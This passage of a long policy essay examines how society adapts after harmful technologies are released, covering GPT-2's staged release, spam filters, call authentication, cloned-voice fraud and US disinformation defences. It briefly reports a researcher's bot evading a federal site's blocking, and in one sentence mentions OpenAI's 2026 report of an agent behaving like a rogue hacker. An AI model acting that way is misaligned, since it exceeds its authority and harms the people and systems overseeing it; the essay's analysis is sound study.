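The best test of an institution's readiness came from outside the partnerships. American federal agencies must consider public comments before making certain decisions, and they already knew that computers could flood them with comments. In 2017, more than 21 million of the 22 million comments on a proposal about internet regulation came from programs that swapped words in a template. Analysts could identify those comments afterwards because the sentences were so similar.

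*Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites* describes how Max Weiss used GPT-2 in October 2019 to write public comments on a proposed change in Idaho. He took the smallest version of the model, public since February, and fine-tuned it on old comments about Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. He skimmed about 2,000 outputs and kept 1,001, which a program on an old laptop submitted to a federal website over four days.

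Weiss's fake comments made up 55% of all the comments the site received. After 897 submissions, the site began to block the laptop submitting them, but his program switched to other internet addresses and submitted the rest. He then recruited 108 people who had shown they could spot obvious fakes and asked them to tell his comments from the others. They were right 49.63% of the time, no better than chance. Weiss told the agency which comments were fake and withdrew them.

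This is decent evidence that people can learn from public release. Weiss needed no permission from OpenAI, and he found a specific weakness in a specific institution that none of the four partnerships had set out to look for. But there is little evidence here that release had led institutions to adapt. Eight months after the first version came out, a government website had no effective protection against it, though the same government had seen a cruder form of the attack two years earlier. Weiss recommended CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out automated visitors, which date from 2003 and don't depend on recognising machine-written prose.

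An experiment in 2020 suggests that elected officials were no better prepared. Researchers sent roughly 35,000 emails on policy questions to more than 7,000 state legislators, half written by people and half by GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2. Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement* explains that they compared how often the legislators replied to each kind. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, takes the results to suggest that legislators could not tell the difference. A reply is only a rough sign that an office believed a person wrote the email, because the office may answer everything it receives. Legislators might also have learned to recognise GPT-2's mistakes and still have failed to recognise emails from GPT-3, a stronger model. That would itself be a problem for OpenAI's argument, since the weaker model is supposed to prepare people for the stronger one.

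It is not known whether the wider public became more sceptical. The Cornell researchers compared one model with another and did not measure how the same readers' trust changed between February and November. Even a measured rise in scepticism would have been ambiguous, because readers who had come to doubt GPT-2's articles and the New York Times equally would have been no better at telling them apart.

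The absence of known misuse does not show that society had adapted. GPT-2 may have been too erratic to be worth a spammer's trouble, or its misuse may have gone unseen. OpenAI expected misuse to become more likely as text generators grew more coherent. Without an attack, nobody could tell whether a defence worked. OpenAI and its partners had some useful measurements of the threat and a detector that they would not rely on alone, but no defence in use with a measured effect. The adaptation lag for machine-written text therefore began in February 2019 and had not ended when the staged release finished.

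The feared use did appear later. *Machine-Made Media* (2023) examined 15.46 million articles from 3,074 news sites and estimated how many were machine-written. In January 2022 the average share was 0.39% on misinformation sites and 0.88% on mainstream ones. During 2022 and 2023 it rose by 474% on the misinformation sites and by 57% on the mainstream ones. The levels are uncertain because a detector's false alarms can greatly distort the estimate when the true share is below 1%, but a steady rate of false alarms would not explain such a rise. The researchers also found 570 articles in which publishers had left a chatbot's error messages.

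### The argument over the caution

Opinion was divided from the start. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to generate and that people had never relied so much on social media for the truth. Others called it a publicity stunt. The EFF, an American digital-rights group, objected to OpenAI's description of it as an experiment in "responsible disclosure". In computer security, that term means keeping a flaw secret until somebody has fixed it and then publishing, but OpenAI had given no date or plan for a full release. The schedule that began in May answered part of this criticism. The rest holds, because readers' gullibility can't be patched like a software flaw, so there was no obvious point at which it would become safe to publish.

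The argument revived in March 2025, when OpenAI presented iterative deployment as the correction of its old belief in a sudden jump to AGI, which had led it to treat GPT-2 with "outsized caution". (The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, quotes a version that has "disproportionate".)

Miles Brundage, who had worked on the GPT-2 release and later led OpenAI's policy research, accused the company of rewriting history (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*). He said that the release "was 100% consistent" with iterative deployment and foreshadowed it, since OpenAI had put the model out in steps and shared lessons at each one. He said that none of this had rested on a belief in sudden progress, and that many security experts had thanked OpenAI for its caution at the time. His larger worry was that a company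 that treats past caution as foolish because no disaster followed will soon demand overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before it delays anything.

The documents from 2019 mostly support Brundage. OpenAI's stated reasons were misuse, the likelihood of replication and the need for publication norms, and it said it was not sure the decision was right. It did not cite sudden jumps to AGI. One piece of evidence supports the company's later account. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told MIT Technology Review in August 2019 that anyone who succeeded in building AGI would need many historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was generating its own. That sounds like a rehearsal, but a company may want practice whether it expects progress to be sudden or gradual.

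By April 2026 Altman had moved closer to Brundage's view. He still called the worry misplaced, but now said it had led OpenAI to discover iterative deployment, which he described as one of the most important things the company had figured out. It is hard to see how the episode could be both the origin of the strategy and an example of the mistake it corrected.

Altman is probably right that the full GPT-2 would have done little harm in February 2019. The model has been public since that November, and the later rise in machine-written news came with much stronger systems. But whether the worry was reasonable depends on what OpenAI could have known at the time. In February it had a model that wrote more convincingly than any before it, but no credibility study, no detector and no way to recall the model once people had downloaded it. Waiting delayed some researchers' access to the largest version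 by several months. Thezvi also argues that the concerns look silly only in hindsight, and adds that iterative deployment is worthwhile only if a company uses it partly to work out when to stop.

GPT-2's staged release also came closer than later releases to the conditions in which people can learn from small steps. Robert Trager, of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a company releases often and changes little each time, and he doubted that OpenAI's newer systems fit that description. The GPT-2 versions differed mainly in size, each between two and three times as large as the last, and the next one was already available to measure.

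Clark, who had since moved to Anthropic, was more self-critical than Brundage. In *GPT-2 five years later*, Clark (2024) recalled a group of "wild-eyed technologists" who had used the model to make very confident claims about safety and policy. In a passage that Willison quotes, Clark wrote that well-founded forecasts of AI risk tend to come true eventually, but that people have often misjudged when, at what scale and how severely. He saw this as a serious problem for anyone who uses imagined future risks to justify present policy. In the longer extract in *GPT2 Five Years On*, he was still confident in one recommendation from 2019, that governments should systematically monitor AI's capabilities and its effects on society.

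A premature warning can also make later ones less believable. In 2026, OpenAI reported that one of its agents had behaved like a rogue hacker. In *Be skeptical of OpenAI’s rogue hacker agent story*, Thickstun cited the GPT-2 announcement as a reason for doubt and suggested that investors who hear that a model is dangerous will conclude that it is powerful.

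## Spam email, robocalls and cloned voices

Automated spam was one of the misuses OpenAI feared from GPT-2, and by 2019 email providers had been fighting spam for about 25 years. Email is probably the best historical case for the idea that exposure to an abuse leads people to build defences against it. Efforts to stop a similar abuse of the telephone network, bulk calls from people who hid their identity, were much less successful.

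Many people first saw spam in April 1994, when Laurence Canter and Martha Siegel, two lawyers in Arizona, advertised their help with the US green card lottery in thousands of discussion groups on Usenet, a network of public message boards. Others soon did the same by email, where sending another million messages cost almost nothing.

Early filters looked for suspicious words. According to MCPmag's *Understanding Bayesian Analysis* (2003), this failed because genuine messages also contained words like "unsubscribe" and spammers switched to spellings such as "V1agra". The programmer Paul Graham spent six months writing such filters. In *A Plan for Spam* (2002), he reported that looking for the word "click" caught 79.7% of his spam and 1.2% of his genuine mail. The last few percent of spam were very hard to catch, and stricter filters blocked more genuine messages. He then had a program work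 out which words mattered. Graham told an interviewer, Haskins, that he had not invented this method, only a variant that worked well and was easy to implement.

### How a Bayesian filter learns

Graham started with about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 genuine ones. For each word, his program calculated the probability that a message containing it was spam:

p = s / (s + 2g)

Here s is the number of times the word occurs in the spam, divided by the number of spam messages, and g is the same figure for genuine mail. Doubling g makes the filter less likely to block genuine messages. If "offer" occurs 720 times in 4,000 spam messages and 40 times in 4,000 genuine ones, s is 0.18, 2g is 0.02 and p is 0.9. A word that occurs only in spam gets 0.99, one that occurs only in genuine mail gets 0.01, and one new to the filter gets 0.4.

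When a message arrives, the filter picks the 15 words whose probabilities are furthest from 0.5 and combines them with Bayes' rule:

P = p₁p₂…pₙ / [p₁p₂…pₙ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)]

Graham treated any message scoring above 0.9 as spam. Suppose a message has only two telling words, "offer" (0.9) and "click" (0.8). Its score is 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.02), or 0.97, so the filter blocks it. If the message also contains "tonight", a word more common in genuine mail (say 0.1), the score drops to 0.80 and the message gets through. The formula treats each word as separate evidence, which isn't strictly true, but in practice few messages scored near the middle.

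Suppose the spammer disguises "offer" as "0ffer", with a zero. The word is new to the filter, so the two-word message scores 0.73 and gets through. Once users have marked several copies as spam, "0ffer" gets a probability of 0.99, because nobody uses it in genuine mail. The same message then scores 0.997, higher than with the normal spelling.

Graham's filter missed fewer than 5 spam messages in 1,000 and blocked no genuine mail. Coding Horror's *Some Plan(s) for Spam* describes a similar program, POPFile, that reached 95% accuracy within a day, 97% within a week and nearly 99% after two months. These results come from individual mailboxes rather than trials, but they show exposure directly improving a defence, since every missed message that gets reported becomes training data. The improvement also carries over to new variants of spam, and OpenAI's argument about successive systems depends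 on the same kind of carry-over.

Graham saw that spammers could beat this method only by making their messages indistinguishable from the recipient's ordinary mail, and he thought the need to make a sales pitch would prevent this. His argument was good for bulk advertising in 2002, but it is weaker when a fraudster uses a language model to write to an accountant in the style of the accountant's boss. The filter can still use the sender's address and the route the message took.

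### Who stopped spam, and what it cost

Graham wanted each user to have a personal filter. The large email providers went further and pooled reports from all their customers, so some users' reports protected others who had never seen a particular scam. The providers therefore did most of the learning, and users contributed by pressing a button to report spam.

The law did less. The CAN-SPAM Act, which the US Congress passed in 2003, allowed unsolicited commercial email if it had honest headers, a postal address and a working way to opt out, but criminals ignored it. Graham had already suggested that laws might help filters even if they didn't reduce the amount of spam sent, because filters could easily recognise the wording the laws required.

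Email also let anyone put any address in the "From" line, a weakness that sender authentication addressed. Under SPF, a standard from the mid-2000s, the owner of a domain, such as a bank, publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail. Under DKIM, the sending server adds a digital signature that the recipient's provider can check. DMARC, which followed in 2012, lets the domain's owner tell providers what to do with messages that fail these checks. Passing the checks doesn't prove that a sender is honest, because a fraudster can register a lookalike domain and authenticate its mail, but providers can then keep a record of what that domain sends.

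Network operators could also attack spam at its source. In November 2008, internet providers cut off McColo, a California hosting company whose servers controlled large networks of hijacked computers. Worldwide spam fell by more than half almost overnight, then returned to roughly its old level within months as spammers moved elsewhere.

Around that time, security companies estimated that spam made up 80 to 90% of all email. The share is now closer to half. HealthTech's *Out Phishing* (2025) reports that a filter at UC San Diego Health, a California hospital system with about 23,000 employees, blocks half of the 30 million emails that arrive each month, or about 650 per employee. If the filter missed one malicious message in a thousand, about 15,000 would get through each month, or two for every three employees.

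Better filters may at first have increased the amount of spam. Graham put the response rate at 15 per million messages at best. A filter that stops 99.5% of messages cuts this to less than one per ten million, so a spammer who wants the same number of customers must send 200 times as many messages. Spammers could afford this for years by using hijacked computers. Graham expected good filters to make spammers give up, but they still send spam, though users see far less of it.

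Rao and Reiley (2012), in *The Economics of Spam*, estimated that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million worldwide. Society therefore lost roughly $100 for every dollar they took in. They note that the cost would have been much higher without firms' investment in anti-spam technology, but there is no equally careful estimate for a world without filters. As a rough guide to the time filters save, a million people who each spend one second deleting a message lose 278 hours in total, and a filter that catches 99.5% of spam cuts this to under an hour and a half.

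Adapting to spam took about eight years if the endpoint is Graham's measured results in August 2002, and about ten if it is when big webmail services gave everyone good filtering. A looser definition of adaptation would shorten that time, because network operators had shared blocklists of spamming computers since 1997. People who run their own small mail servers fared worse, because large providers often distrust unfamiliar senders and block their genuine mail.

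The gain has lasted against bulk advertising but not against targeted fraud. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which compiles complaints to the bureau's internet crime centre, puts 2025 losses to business email compromise at $3.05 billion, an average of about $123,000 per complaint. In this fraud, a criminal poses as a manager or supplier and asks for a payment. One convincing email is enough, so blocking millions of spam messages gives little protection.

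### Whether users learned too

Users might also have learned to recognise malicious emails themselves, as OpenAI implies when it talks of people experiencing the downsides of AI. The best evidence comes from a randomised trial of 19,789 employees at UC San Diego Health, which Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) analysed in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*. The hospital system sent each employee one fake phishing email a month for eight months in 2023. Employees in four of five equal-sized groups saw a training page if they clicked on the link, and each group had a different kind of page. The control group saw only an error message.

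Training barely helped. Averaged over the trial's ten emails, the control group clicked 13.8% of the time, and the rate for the trained groups was 1.7 percentage points lower. An attacker may need only one click. In a company of 20,000 people, a reduction of that size would prevent about 340 clicks on a typical message and leave about 2,400.

Whether employees clicked depended far more on which email they received than on their training. Fewer than 2% of recipients clicked on a fake notice about their Outlook password, but 31% clicked on one about vacation policy. By the end of the study, 56% of employees had clicked at least once. Employees who had just taken the standard annual security course did no better than those who had last taken it more than a year earlier.

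Ho and colleagues give two reasons for the small effect. Only about a tenth of recipients fell for a typical email, so the rest got no lesson that month. Those who did get one mostly ignored it. More than half of the training sessions ended within 10 seconds, and fewer than 24% of users completed the material. People who finished an interactive lesson were 19% less likely to click on a later email, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

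Earlier studies often found larger benefits, but many took place in laboratories or had no control group. Without one, a company that sends a less tempting email later in the year will think its staff have learned something. In a 15-month trial with 14,000 employees, Lain and colleagues found that trained staff did slightly worse than untrained staff. Their later, smaller study found a small improvement, but an email warning of consequences for future failures worked as well as training, which suggests that staff benefited more from the reminder than from the lesson.

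These trials show that additional exposure, even with immediate feedback, adds very little protection. They don't show that people are as gullible as they were in 1994, because everyone in them, including the control groups, had years of experience with email and couldn't be compared with people who had none. The hospital system also had to set its filters to let the fake emails through.

### Caller ID and call authentication

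Caller ID could be faked, like the "From" line of an email, because the caller's equipment supplied the number displayed and the network passed it on without checking. Internet calling then made it cheap to place thousands of robocalls, automated calls that play a recorded message, while showing a local number or a bank's. Around 2004, companies began selling the public the ability to fake a number, known as spoofing. In 2010, Congress banned spoofing with intent to defraud, but the ban was hard to enforce when investigators could not easily tell where a call had started.

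In December 2019, Congress passed the TRACED Act. It told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the telecoms regulator, to make phone companies adopt STIR/SHAKEN, a pair of standards for authenticating calls, on the parts of their networks that use internet technology. The large carriers had to comply by the end of June 2021. A call passes through four steps:

1. The caller's carrier decides how far it can vouch for the number. It gives an A if it knows the customer and knows that the customer may use the number, a B if it knows only the customer, and a C if it knows only where the call entered its network.
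2. The carrier puts the grade, both phone numbers and the time into a small digital token and signs it with a secret key.
3. The token travels with the call from network to network.
4. The recipient's carrier uses a public certificate to check who signed the token and whether anyone has altered it. It can then show that the number is verified, add a warning or use the result in deciding whether to block the call.

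The system makes it much harder to forge a number on a call that stays on modern networks. Older telephone equipment can't carry the token, so a call that passes through any of it loses the token. Calls from abroad often arrive with only a C grade. Smaller carriers got extra time to comply. A careless or complicit carrier can give a fraudster an A, and a fraudster who rents a real number is even entitled to one, because the grade reflects the caller's right to use the number, not the purpose of the call. Customers with traditional landlines, many of them older people, get the least protection.

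The effect of call authentication is hard to isolate. Complaints about unwanted calls to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, fell by more than half between 2021 and 2024. Call-blocking apps and action against the carriers that let robocalls in may explain part of the drop, and some people may have given up complaining. Even if authentication caused much of the drop, the adaptation lag, counted from 2004, was at least 17 years.

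Fox Business' *Older Americans lost up to $81.5B in the past year* reports that scams beginning with a phone call had the highest median loss among older adults, $2,210, compared with $650 for those beginning on social media.

### Cloned voices and the people who lose money

Cheap voice cloning reached the public in January 2023, when the start-up ElevenLabs opened its tool to anyone. Within days, users had made cloned celebrity voices read out abuse, and the company restricted cloning to paying customers. The developer clearly learned from the release, but its response did not help the people who would receive calls made with cloned voices.

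OpenAI tried to prepare people for voice cloning without releasing its tool to the public. In March 2024, it announced Voice Engine, which could copy a voice from a 15-second sample. It gave the tool to a small group of partners and urged banks to stop using voices to identify customers. Competitors were already selling similar tools, so withholding Voice Engine gave people little extra time to prepare, but OpenAI could advise banks without a public launch.

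In February 2024, weeks after a robocall in New Hampshire imitated Joe Biden's voice, the FCC ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under a 1991 law on robocalls. Callers therefore generally need the recipient's consent to use them. The ruling gave authorities a clearer basis for penalties, but impersonating a grandchild to steal money was already illegal.

Known losses to "distress" scams, in which the caller uses a cloned voice to imitate a relative in trouble, are surprisingly small. The FBI received 22,364 complaints in 2025 that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million, about 4% of all the losses reported to it. Investment fraud accounted for $632 million of this, and distress scams for just over $5 million. The true figure for distress scams must be higher, because many victims never report the crime and some never learn that the voice was fake. But even if it were ten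 times higher, it would be far below the $8.6 billion lost to ordinary investment fraud. Cloned voices are also used in other frauds, including fake celebrity endorsements of investments and calls from a supposed boss.

Reported losses of all kinds rise steeply with age. The first two columns of figures below come from the FBI's data for 2025, and the third divides one by the other:

| Age | Complaints | Reported losses | Average per complaint |
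|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20 | 31,254 | $67 million | $2,100 |
| 20–29 | 112,069 | $563 million | $5,000 |
| 30–39 | 153,293 | $1.7 billion | $11,100 |
| 40–49 | 167,066 | $3.0 billion | $17,700 |
| 50–59 | 124,820 | $3.7 billion | $29,600 |
| 60 and over | 201,266 | $7.7 billion | $38,500 |

Older people have more to lose to scams, but they don't necessarily fall for them more easily. Novak (2026) points out in *New Data Show How Much Worse Scams Are Getting for Americans* that Americans aged 62 to 80 hold about half of the country's wealth. Still, losses among people aged 60 and over rose by 59% in a single year, while complaints rose by 37%.

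The FTC's separately collected reports show the same trend. People aged 60 and over reported losing $600 million to fraud in 2020, $2.4 billion in 2024 and $3 billion in 2025. Very large losses, often from investment scams, romance scams or impersonation, caused most of the increase up to 2024 (FTC, 2025). *Reported fraud losses among older Americans hit $3 billion in 2025* (Inland News Today, 2026) reports that the 6% of older victims who lost at least $100,000 accounted for 70% of the 2025 total. The number of these victims rose from 1,136 in 2020 to 6,769 in 2025. The FTC estimates that this age group's true losses in 2025, including unreported fraud, were between about $13 billion and $119.5 billion, a range too wide to detect a modest improvement in people's defences.

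Reported losses among all ages reached about $16 billion in 2025, a quarter more than the year before, according to the FTC (2026). Imposter scams accounted for $3.5 billion, nearly three times as much as in 2020. In some of the costliest, scammers use a fake security alert to persuade people to move their savings to "protect" them. Since 2024, the FTC has had a rule against impersonating businesses and government agencies, and it has obtained over $70 million for consumers in cases under the rule, about 2% of one year's reported losses to imposter scams. In June 2026 it helped to run a two-week campaign about things that businesses and government agencies will "never ever" do, such as demanding a transfer. The phishing trials give some reason to prefer a short reminder like this to a long lesson, but the campaign's effect on losses has not been measured yet.

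People may have adapted even though losses have risen, and losses might have been higher if they hadn't. Scammers may be making many more attempts, and cryptocurrency has made large sums easier to steal. Fraud has also shifted towards social media, where losses to scams are now eight times their 2020 level, according to the FTC's *Reported losses to scams on social media eight times higher* (2026). But no defence against cloned voices has a measured effect at scale, so the adaptation lag is nearly four years and growing.

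### Why email adapted faster

Spam cost email providers money because it filled their servers, and customers who saw too much of it could move to a competitor, so a provider benefited from building a better filter. Phone companies had less reason to block robocalls. Carriers generally earn money from the calls they carry, and some small ones built their business on robocalls, while the people who answered bore the losses.

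Email is also easier to filter than phone calls. A provider can take a few seconds to examine the whole message before the recipient sees it, and can put a doubtful one in a spam folder where the recipient may still find it. A phone company must decide whether to connect a call based on the number and the calling pattern, because the voice and the story come only after the recipient answers. A wrongly blocked call could be from a hospital. Phone companies also had a legal duty to connect calls, and the FCC didn't make clear until 2019 that they could block suspected robocalls without asking each customer first.

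An email provider could install a spam filter on its own, and its customers benefited at once. Call authentication, by contrast, needs the caller's carrier, the recipient's carrier and every network between them to take part. A carrier that signs its calls gains little if other networks drop the signature, so it took an act of Congress to get most carriers to start signing.

Bayesian spam filters improved because each spam report came with a copy of the message, but similar data is scarce for cloned voices. Few people record the call that cheated them, and phone companies can't listen to everyone's conversations to collect examples. More exposure therefore leads to more victims without automatically improving detection. A phone could check calls for artificial speech on the device itself, but its detector would have to keep up with each new generation of voice models.

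Banks are better placed to act because they can delay a payment whatever the voice sounded like. Bank payments accounted for the largest losses of any payment method in the FTC's 2025 data, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*. American banks often owe nothing to customers who were tricked into authorising transfers, so they have less reason to intervene than email providers had to stop spam. Britain strengthened its banks' incentive in October 2024 by generally requiring them to reimburse customers for such payments up to £85,000, with the sending and receiving banks splitting the cost.

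## Disinformation on social media since 2016

After the 2016 US presidential election, platforms, universities and governments built defences against disinformation, which is false or misleading content spread deliberately. By the 2026 midterm elections, the US government had closed or cut most of its own defences, and some private ones had gone too. Spam filters have lasted partly because almost nobody objects when an email provider blocks spam, whereas many people want to read political falsehoods and some politicians gain from them.

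### How long it took to notice

The Internet Research Agency, a company in St Petersburg with close links to the Russian government, paid staff to pose as Americans on social media. It began targeting American audiences in about 2014, and the New York Times Magazine described its methods in June 2015. Even so, two days after the 2016 election Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, called it "a pretty crazy idea" that fake news on Facebook had influenced the result. US intelligence agencies publicly discussed the company in January 2017, but Facebook did not disclose until September that it had sold the company advertising. In October Facebook told Congress that Russian content could have reached 126 million of its users. The Senate Intelligence Committee published its account of the social media campaign in October 2019.

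Facebook had much of the evidence all along, including political adverts paid for in roubles, but its security staff had concentrated on hacking, malware, spam and fraud. This limits the claim that developers learn from deployment, since a company with complete logs can still miss a harm it isn't looking for.

### What the campaign did to voters

The best evidence covers Twitter. *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) linked the survey answers of 1,496 American users to the posts in their feeds during the eight months before the 2016 election. The pollster YouGov surveyed the same people first in April 2016, then just before the election and again afterwards, so the researchers could track changes in each person's views.

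The Russian posts mostly reached people who didn't need persuading. 1% of users accounted for 70% of the exposures, and 10% accounted for 98%. Strong Republicans had about nine times as many Russian posts in their feeds as Democrats or independents did. In the last month of the campaign, the average feed contained about 4 Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians.

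Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between the number of Russian posts in a person's feed and changes in that person's policy positions, vote, or perception of how far apart the candidates were. Their central estimate is that the posts lowered support for Trump among Twitter users by 0.18 percentage points, with a 90% interval from a fall of 1.15 points to a rise of 0.78.

Even at the top of that range, the Twitter posts alone very probably did not decide the election. Hillary Clinton needed all three of Wisconsin, Pennsylvania and Michigan to win, and she lost each by less than 0.8 percentage points. But only about 21% of American adults used Twitter. If 0.78% of those users had switched from Clinton to Trump, and they voted at the same rate as everyone else, the margin would have moved by about 0.33 points (0.78 × 0.21 × 2, because each switch takes a vote from one side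 and gives it to the other). That is less than half of Trump's 0.77-point margin in Wisconsin.

That conclusion doesn't extend to the whole Russian effort. Eady and colleagues could not examine Facebook, Instagram or the hacking of Democratic emails, which produced weeks of news coverage. They knew which posts appeared in a feed but not which ones the user read, and they relied on Twitter's own list of Russian accounts. Their data are also observational. People chose whom to follow, and that choice affected both what they saw and how they were likely to vote. The sample is too small to detect an effect on one group, such as Black Americans, whom the Senate committee found to be the Russian company's main target.

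They also raise the possibility that the campaign did most of its damage by convincing Americans that it had worked. Doubts about whether Trump had won fairly in 2016 may have made people more willing to believe claims of fraud in 2020. If so, officials and researchers who exaggerate a foreign threat can worsen the harm they are trying to prevent.

### What people built

The response was quick once it began, and much of it was new:

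| Started | Defence | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Facebook's payments to outside fact-checkers | Ended in the US in 2025 |
| 2016 | Global Engagement Center, a State Department office that countered foreign propaganda | Closed in December 2024 |
| 2017 | Foreign Influence Task Force at the FBI | Ended in February 2025 |
| 2018 | Platforms' public reports on the networks of fake accounts they remove | Some companies still publish them |
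| 2018 | Election work at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | Largely absent from the 2026 midterms |
| 2018 | EU Code of Practice on Disinformation, a voluntary agreement with platforms | Twitter left in 2023; the code became part of EU platform law in 2025 |
| 2019 | Stanford Internet Observatory and a similar centre at the University of Washington | Stanford's election work ended; Washington's centre carried on |
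| 2022 | Foreign Malign Influence Center, which coordinated US intelligence on the subject | The government announced its break-up in 2025 |
| 2022 | EU Digital Services Act | In force |

There is some evidence that Facebook's measures worked. The economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Chuan Yu tracked 569 sites known for false news from 2015 to mid-2018. Users' interactions with these sites rose on both Facebook and Twitter until the end of 2016, then fell sharply on Facebook while continuing to rise on Twitter. The ratio of Facebook interactions to Twitter shares fell by 60%. Twitter is a useful comparison because it did less about false news at the time, but Facebook changed several things at once, including how much news it showed overall. Some publishers may also have moved to new web addresses the economists weren't tracking.

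Fact-checking was one of those changes. According to PolitiFact, one of the organisations that took part, Meta (Facebook's parent company) showed fact-checkers material that might be false, and they chose which claims to investigate. When they rated a post false or misleading, Meta showed it to fewer people and notified those who had shared it. In experiments, corrections generally reduce belief in false claims, at least for a while. No one knows how much the programme reduced belief in falsehoods across Facebook.

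The evidence for the other defences is weaker. Platforms report how many accounts they removed, which measures their activity rather than harm. The observatories at Stanford and Washington led the Election Integrity Partnership, which tracked rumours about the 2020 election and reported some to the platforms. By its own count, the platforms labelled, removed or restricted about 35% of the links it reported. This shows that the partnership influenced the platforms, but not whether voters were better informed. CISA passed information between federal and local officials and corrected rumours about voting. Nobody has a good estimate of what this prevented, and if foreign posts had as little direct effect elsewhere as they seem to have had on Twitter, there may have been little to prevent.

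The adaptation lag for false news on Facebook was therefore about four years, counting from 2014 to the measured decline by mid-2018, while the lag for covert foreign campaigns has no clear end.

By 2020, the threat had also shifted from foreign impostors to Americans themselves. The most damaging falsehood of that election, that Trump had won it, came from the president and his supporters, many of whom believed it. Few people object when a platform removes a Russian account posing as an American, but a platform that restricts what real Americans say about an election is interfering in domestic politics. Institutions built to deal with foreign impostors had become involved in restricting domestic speech.

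### The charge of censorship

Republicans in Congress accused the researchers of helping the government suppress speech it disliked. The critics had at least one strong example. In October 2020, Twitter blocked links to a New York Post story about emails from a laptop belonging to Joe Biden's son Hunter, and Facebook limited the story's reach. Both companies suppressed a genuine story because the release of hacked material in 2016 had taught them to expect another. The emails had not come from a Russian hack, other newspapers later authenticated many of them, and Twitter's chief executive admitted that blocking the links was wrong.

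Defenders of the work replied that researchers have free speech too, and that reporting a post to a platform leaves the decision with the platform. In June 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that plaintiffs who accused federal officials of unlawfully pressing platforms to remove posts had no standing, because they had not shown that the officials were responsible for the restrictions they complained of. The Court therefore did not decide how much pressure a government may put on a platform.

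By then, according to Michigan Public (2024), lawsuits, subpoenas and document requests had already cost the researchers' institutions millions of dollars in legal fees, and the Election Integrity Partnership had said it would not work on the 2024 election or later ones. In June 2024, Platformer reported in *The Stanford Internet Observatory is being dismantled* that the eight-person observatory was winding down after five years. Its founding director had left the previous November, and its research director left when Stanford did not renew her contract.

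People close to the events disagree about what happened to the Stanford Internet Observatory and why. Jim Jordan, the Republican who led the congressional investigation, celebrated with the words "Free speech wins again!", according to Jackson (2024), in *What the Fate of the Stanford Internet Observatory Means for Disinformation Research*. The Washington Times described a victory for free-speech advocates who had accused the observatory of promoting widespread censorship. In Scientific American, the Stanford academic in charge instead cited difficulty raising money and his decision to align the centre with his own research after the previous director left. GeekWire reported that university officials denied the observatory was closing. The political and financial explanations may both be partly true, since legal costs and political attacks make fundraising harder. The University of Washington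 faced similar attacks and kept a team of about 20 researchers, so political pressure alone did not determine the outcome.

In January 2025, two weeks before Trump returned to office, Meta announced it would end its US fact-checking programme. Zuckerberg said fact-checkers had been "too politically biased" and had destroyed more trust than they created, according to Nieman Lab. He also called the recent elections a "cultural tipping point" towards free speech, in remarks that PBS published. Asked by a reporter, Trump said Zuckerberg was "probably" responding to Trump's past threats (OPB's *Meta says it will end fact checking* (2025)).

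The accusation of bias is hard to test. OPB cites research finding that Republicans circulated more unfounded claims, in which case an impartial fact-checker would also flag Republicans more often. But researchers have to decide which claims count as unfounded, and a critic who distrusts the fact-checkers will probably distrust the researchers too. OPB adds that researchers lack the data to prove bias across a whole platform. Meta replaced fact-checkers with a version of the community notes used on X (formerly Twitter). Users write the corrections, and a note appears only if people who usually disagree find it helpful. This partly answers the complaint about bias, but notes are slow to appear on divisive topics because they require that agreement.

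Government units were easier to close. Congress let the Global Engagement Center's authority lapse in December 2024, after Republican members had accused the center of supporting groups that rated American news outlets. In February 2025 the attorney general, Pam Bondi, ended the FBI task force, citing other priorities and the risk of political abuse. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, closed the Global Engagement Center's smaller successor that April, saying that it had censored Americans. In August Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, announced a break-up of the Foreign Malign Influence Center, which she called redundant.

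### The 2026 midterms

The Council on Foreign Relations' *Are the U.S. Midterms Vulnerable to Foreign Meddling?* explains that Obama, Trump in his first term and Biden all took steps against foreign influence, and that the second Trump administration reversed many of them. The first Trump administration had created CISA. The article also notes that Trump was still warning of a foreign threat in July 2026, when he said in a televised address that foreign powers could attack American election infrastructure.

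CISA had run a war room for every federal election since 2018 to help local officials exchange intelligence quickly and to warn the public about foreign disinformation. In November 2026 it was largely absent, according to New York Times reporting in Political Wire's *CISA Retreats From Election Security Ahead of Midterms* (2026). CNN found that the channels for telling election officials about foreign threats were at their weakest since the 2016 vote (Political Wire, *Election Officials Brace for Foreign Threats*, 2026). CBS News' *Trump zeroes in on election security* reports that the administration had cut thousands of workers across the government whose jobs included keeping elections secure. Clark and Mannix (2026) report in *This cybersecurity agency is supposed to protect U.S. elections* that the president's 2027 budget proposal would cut another $700 million from CISA, which could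 mean 900 more layoffs.

Closing an office can also damage local officials' trust in the agency. Early in Trump's second term, political appointees asked CISA to secretly acquire a voting machine, hack it and report the results to the White House without telling the manufacturer about any flaws. Mannix (2026), in *Election Officials Fear Trump Has Compromised Cybersecurity Agency*, reports that employees feared someone would use the findings to dispute an election. They told the appointees it was impossible, partly because the people who could have done it had just lost their jobs. A later administration could rehire technicians within a year or so, but it would probably need longer to persuade local officials of both parties to share their problems with the agency again.

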